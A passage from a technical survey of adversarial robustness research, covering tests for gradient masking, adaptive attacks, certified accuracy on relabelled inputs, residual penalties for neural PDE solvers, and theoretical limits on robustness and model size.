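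Dai and co-workers benchmarked 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews this work and reports that robustness to the worst of the attacks was below random guessing, even where average robustness had improved.

Training can also flatten the loss only in the directions tested during training, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone claiming robustness should state which perturbations the claim covers. A successful l∞ attack doesn't refute a claim of robustness to l2 perturbations, although it may show that the defence has little practical use.

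### A testing procedure

These checks can be combined into one procedure:

1. State the norm and the largest permitted perturbation. Choose inputs from outside the training data, and measure the difference between the two highest scores in 32-bit arithmetic.
2. Compute finite differences with steps from about 0.0001 up to the largest permitted perturbation.
3. Compare the small-step results with automatic gradients, both along the gradient and in random directions.
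4. Run gradient-based attacks with increasing numbers of steps and increasing budgets, and compare them with random perturbations of the same size.
5. Run an attack that does not use gradients.
6. Design an attack for this particular network, using everything known about how it works.
7. For each input, divide the margin by the slope, using the dual norm. Report the median and the lowest percentiles, along with the smallest distance at which any attack succeeded.

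The table shows what each test can detect and what it can miss.

| Test | Problem it can detect | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several step sizes | Rounding, staircases and kinks along the tested directions | Steep directions that nobody tested |
| Finite differences against automatic gradients | Missing or incorrect derivatives | Correct derivatives that are misleading further away |
| More attack steps and larger budgets | Attacks that stop too early or follow a poor direction | Obstacles that affect every attack of the same kind |
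| Gradient-free attack | Useless gradients when the outputs are still informative | Saturated, noisy or flat outputs |
| Adaptive attack | The weaknesses that its designer thought of | Other weaknesses |
| Distribution of margin over slope | Rescaling and a minority of unstable inputs | Slopes that steepen away from the input |

The last two steps also serve as a check on each other. If an attack succeeds at a shorter distance than the ratio of margin to slope, the score must be steeper somewhere between the input and the adversarial example than it is at the input, so the measured slope understates how sensitive the score is near that input.

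Some of these tests are informative only if they are designed carefully. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) compared finite differences with automatic gradients to show that their defence, a set of randomly chosen image filters, doesn't mask gradients. They used steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in ten random directions per image. The median difference between the two slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as agreement. But the median gradient length was 1.67, which for a 224 × 224 colour image implies a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction, so the error was at least as large as the slopes being tested. Testing along the gradient, where the slope would be about 1.67, would have been much more informative.

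An October 2026 paper on a quantum form of attention, *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), sets its tests in advance and makes no claim of robustness if one fails:

- PGD with a very large budget must change the decision.
- PGD must raise the loss more than a random perturbation does.
- A gradient-free attack must not raise the loss more than PGD does.
- The reported loss must not fall as the budget grows.

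All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but each test used only one example per combination. The last test is also almost impossible to fail, because the reported loss for each budget is the highest found at that budget or any smaller one. The paper reports that in separate PGD runs, the loss did fall at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases.

### Why passing every test is not proof

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five common signs of gradient masking, and many researchers began to treat the absence of all five as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give the list:

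- single-step attacks work better than multi-step ones;
- attacks without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks with access;
- attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples;
- a larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

They then showed that a defence could pass and still rely on masking. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights every time it runs, and training sets the amount. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. But each gradient came from a single run, so it partly reflected that run's noise. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at every step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, lower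 than without the defence.

Adaptive attacks can change the result completely. One such attack, expectation over transformation, averages gradients over a network's randomness. A reduced version of DRIFT, without the terms that make the filters' gradients conflict, had 75.7% accuracy when the attacker ignored the filters and 3.7% when the attacker averaged over them. The full version kept 53.8% under the same adaptive attack. That figure may still be too high, because the defence is designed to give attackers conflicting gradients, and a better attack might rely less on those gradients.

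Gradient-free attacks can fail on the same networks as gradient-based ones. Gomes tested a published defence called Feature Scatter with PGD and with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs. At 8/255 the network had 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, so the SPSA result seemed to confirm the PGD result. PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image, as it should. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.0%. Doubling the PGD budget to 16/255 had lowered accuracy by only six points, which was one warning sign.

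Gomes also proposes a test that needs less computation, comparing the directions of a single-step attack and a PGD attack. The average cosine between them was 0.72 for an adversarially trained network, 0.48 for Feature Scatter and only 0.06 for the standard ResNet-18, yet PGD succeeded every time on the ResNet-18. A low cosine therefore shows that the gradient's direction changes quickly, but is not by itself evidence that attacks are failing.

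Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because a defence works only if no attack can defeat it. A successful attack gives an upper limit on an input's stability radius, but a lower limit can't be established by failed attacks, however many are tried. *Auto-ART* adds that no single procedure for detecting masking yet covers all four of deterministic systems, randomised systems, multimodal systems and AI agents.

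Testing can miss an unstable decision entirely, as an artificial example shows. Suppose a network's decisions on CIFAR-10 images are perfectly stable, and someone changes its output only inside a ball of radius 0.001 whose centre lies 0.3 away from one image. Scores and gradients outside the ball are unchanged, so attacks that never enter it cannot detect it. Random sampling would almost certainly never find it either, because it fills only about 10⁻⁷⁶¹⁰ of the volume within a distance of 0.3 of the image, but the person who put it there knows exactly where it is. Ruling out such a ball requires a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood, and the software that checks the proof must be free of the errors that researchers have found in published certifiers.

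## When an insensitive prediction is the wrong one

A network can be insensitive to a perturbation, even provably so, and still be wrong because the perturbation changed the correct answer. The network's outputs should then change too, and the data determine the minimum steepness of that change.

### The smallest slope that fits the data

Suppose a two-class score has to be +m at one input and −m at another, and the inputs are a distance D apart. The score changes by 2m over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

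L ≥ 2m/D.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in l∞. Scores of +1 and −1 on that pair require the Lipschitz constant L to be at least 9.4. If training limits L to 1, the two scores can differ by at most 0.212. With scores of 0.106 and −0.106, the classifier labels both images correctly but gives each correct class a probability of only 53%.

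Lowering L therefore reduces this classifier's confidence but not its accuracy, and the best radius it can guarantee for both images is still D/2, or 0.106. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that any classifier with zero training error must have a large Lipschitz constant if training points from different classes are very close together. If the points are identical, no function can fit both labels. Yang and colleagues found one image in SVHN that appears more than once with different labels.

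In regression, the output is a quantity, so rescaling it would change the prediction. If the correct outputs are 3 and 5 for inputs 0.1 apart, the slope between them is 20. A model with L = 10 can separate its outputs by at most 1, so its errors on the two inputs add up to at least 1.

### Changes that people see and networks miss

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that give the same output for images that people would put in different classes. They built a reversible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The first 1,000 numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the prediction.

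The researchers took the scores from one ImageNet photograph and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. For a standard ResNet-152, a gradient-based search found images that looked like one photograph but had approximately the same scores as another.

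Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using all of it. To counter this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and the main network to leave no information about the label in those numbers.

The images in that study could differ by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that alter the true class but stay within the size limits used in robustness tests. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand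 in an image editor.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

| Alteration | Largest change per pixel | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues next tested networks on the program's images whose most common human label had changed. For changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33% of these images, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 gave it to none. Networks trained against larger perturbations did worse on these images. A year earlier, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had also found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than undefended ones to such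 changes.

The conflict arises because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Suppose the nearest image of another class is at distance 3 from a digit, and a harmless variation of the digit is at distance 5. A classifier that is stable only up to distance 2 may mislabel the harmless variation, but one that is stable up to 5 must mislabel the image at 3. A better distance measure would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

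Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set contains few images of this kind. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so crude features work unusually well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect that clue, but a person wouldn't rely on it. Adding shifts and rotations to the training data made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations were still worse than an undefended network.

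### Certificates that protect errors

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network kept the original label on 96% of all 100 images that their program had altered within this limit, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The 63% and 12% match the shares of images to which people still gave the original label, as expected from a network that hardly responded to the alterations.

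The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it shows only that the network's decision stays the same. Certified accuracy also assumes that the correct label stays the same. If that assumption fails, a larger certified radius means the network is provably wrong on more inputs.

A certificate can also apply to a prediction that was wrong before any perturbation. If a two-class network with L = 1 labels a benign scan as malignant with a score of 4, no change to the image smaller than 4 can alter that decision. Certified accuracy doesn't count such predictions, but a deployed system has no labels to identify them. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the model runs, and that no current approach comes close to doing this.

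### Systems that amplify small inputs

A consistency penalty on a classifier assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input changes slightly. In a physical simulation, changing the input usually changes the correct output, sometimes by a large factor.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StablePDENet*, train neural operators, networks that map one function to another, such as the forces on an object to its response. One of their examples is the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady vibrations:

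−u″ − κ²u = f,

where f is the applied force, u is the response and κ sets the frequency. On an interval of length 1 with fixed ends, a force shaped like the nth sine wave produces a response of the same shape, multiplied by 1/((nπ)² − κ²). If κ is close to 3π, the third wave is near resonance and the response is large. The greatest amplification is 0.031 at κ = 3.5π and 0.528 at κ = 3π + 0.1, which is 17 times as much.

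If a penalty held the network's amplification to 0.05 in the second case, the network would miss about 91% of the response to any change in the third wave. A penalty on all output change would reduce this correct response along with any spurious ones.

Huang and colleagues instead penalise changes in the network's error. Write G(a) for the network's output on input a, S(a) for the true solution and E(a) = G(a) − S(a) for the error. Then

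G(a + δ) − G(a) = [S(a + δ) − S(a)] + [E(a + δ) − E(a)].

The first bracket is the system's real response, which the network should reproduce. Only the second should shrink.

Computing E directly would require the true solution. The method avoids this by using the residual r(a), the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. For a linear equation Au = Ba, where A and B are known operators, the residual is AG(a) − Ba. Since AS(a) = Ba, this equals AE(a), and therefore

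E(a + δ) − E(a) = A⁻¹[r(a + δ) − r(a)].

If A⁻¹ is bounded, a small change in the residual guarantees a small change in the error. The penalty is the squared change in the residual divided by the squared size of the perturbation. Training adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on attacked inputs. Both are computed from the residual, so training needs no solved examples. A similar bound holds for nonlinear equations under further conditions. The guarantee weakens near resonance because A⁻¹ is large there.

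The table gives relative errors, averaged over five training runs. For the first three equations, perturbations change each input value by up to 0.10. For Helmholtz, with κ = 3π + 0.1, they reach up to 10% of the input's l2 norm. The error on a perturbed input is measured against a solution newly computed for that input.

| Equation | Plain, clean | Plain, perturbed | Attacked inputs, clean | Attacked inputs, perturbed | With residual penalty, clean | With residual penalty, perturbed |
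|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1.2% | 106% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Poisson | 6.6% | 1,560% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Burgers | 6.4% | 89% | 7.3% | 28% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Helmholtz | 17.7% | 18.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The residual penalty roughly halved the error on perturbed inputs for the first three equations, compared with training on attacked inputs alone. On clean inputs, the plain network was still the most accurate for the heat and Burgers equations. Huang and colleagues designed the perturbations to fool the plain network and reused them on the other two networks, which might do worse against perturbations designed to fool them.

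In the Helmholtz example, the largest local amplification was 0.514 with the residual penalty and 0.506 without it. The true value was 0.528, so the penalty didn't suppress the real response. For the other three equations, the networks responded too strongly. Even with the penalty, the heat network's response to the perturbations was about three times the true one. Huang and colleagues didn't train a network with a penalty on all output change, so the case against that penalty is purely mathematical.

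A network can also have the right amount of sensitivity and still predict the response to a perturbation poorly. At κ = 3.5π, the plain network's output changed by almost exactly the right amount on average, but partly in the wrong direction, so its error in predicting the true response was about twice that of the network with the residual penalty.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that this is unavoidable for some tasks, and construct an example with labels +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus noise with standard deviation 1.

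With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless on its own, but averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look like they came from the other class, so that their average gives the right label less than 1% of the time.

No classifier can avoid this conflict between accuracy and robustness. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases, and an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features there. If its accuracy is 99%, its errors make up only 1% of all cases, so it gets at most a fifth of the misleading ones wrong. But an attack on an ordinary case, where the strong feature is right, makes the weak features misleading and produces an input that looks exactly like one of those 5%. The classifier will usually follow the weak features there too,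 so it will be right at most a fifth of the time. This limits its robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap like this. They measured the l∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class, then did the same between test and training images.

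| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance between classes is more than twice the attack size, so no attacked image can be within the attack size of images from two classes.

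If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class nearest to the input is perfectly robust to perturbations smaller than r, because they leave an image within r of its own class and more than r from every other. The distances to each class, divided by r, have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the noise is unbounded, so the classes overlap. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in that example does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. When the strong feature was already misleading, the attack leaves every feature pointing to the other class, so it is debatable whether the original label is still correct.

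Building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, including those outside the data set, which amounts to having solved the task. The human study by Tramèr and colleagues also shows that distances within a data set can be misleading. People relabelled 21% of the MNIST digits that the program changed by up to 0.3, even though digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, which suggests that changes of this size are safe.

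Still, Yang and colleagues argue convincingly that much of the lost accuracy comes from how networks are trained. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had 93% accuracy on attacked training images but 44% on attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 84.7%, but was still nine points below that of ordinary training.

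More recent work also attributes much of the difficulty to generalisation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) emphasises the amount of training data. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorising their labels, and that removing those images from training improved robust accuracy on new images.

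### The number of parameters for a smooth fit

Fitting the training data smoothly can also require a much larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider labels that are partly random, so that even the best possible predictor has some error. If a model fits n training examples more closely than this noise level, its l2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

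√(nd/p),

where d is the number of input dimensions and p is the number of parameters. The full bound also contains logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the training error is below the noise level.

The proof for random labels of +1 and −1 has three main steps:

1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L. By concentration of measure, it takes nearly the same value at most inputs, so at least one of the values +1 and −1 must be rare. Its probability is at most about e^(−d/L²).
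2. About half of the n labels require the rare value, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound on L.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images and d = 784 pixels per image. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a model with 60,000 parameters must have an L of at least 28, and lowering this minimum to 1 takes 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are also enough, by placing a smooth bump at each training point.

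Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d is probably much smaller. Using rough guesses for d, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call these estimates highly speculative. LipNeXt, the largest of the certified networks, has two billion parameters.

The law holds only if no parameter is enormous, and three-layer networks with huge weights can violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved that the law needs no such limit for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. With m hidden units, L must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that each kink causes a jump in slope that other units can't cancel, so a small L keeps the kinks small whatever the original weights were.

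The law of robustness also requires the inputs to satisfy a strong form of concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to distributions with more frequent extreme values. The bound stays the same if the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n, and becomes weaker for larger models.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, in which a model with too few parameters can fit its training data only with steep scores or weak confidence. Steep scores mean larger slopes and weak confidence means smaller margins, and either one reduces the guaranteed radius.

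None of these results guarantees that a large network will be robust. According to Peter, a simple model in which only the last layer is trained, on top of random features, stays sensitive however many parameters it has. The law also applies only to models that fit noise in their labels, so it does not cover a model whose training stops before that point.

### A predicted plateau near 90%

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how much adversarial training can gain from larger networks and more data. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the network's size, the number of images and their quality.

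They used these formulas to choose the settings for a network that reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from a previous best of 71.1%. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took a little over 10²¹.

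To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

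If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but three labellers from the research team are a very small sample. They also mislabelled some of the original images, so the attack can't have caused all their errors. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might mislead them more often.

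Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so most of the gap between them remains on images that people can still recognise. Brau and colleagues gave 74% as the best result in October 2026, which suggests that little further progress had been made by then.
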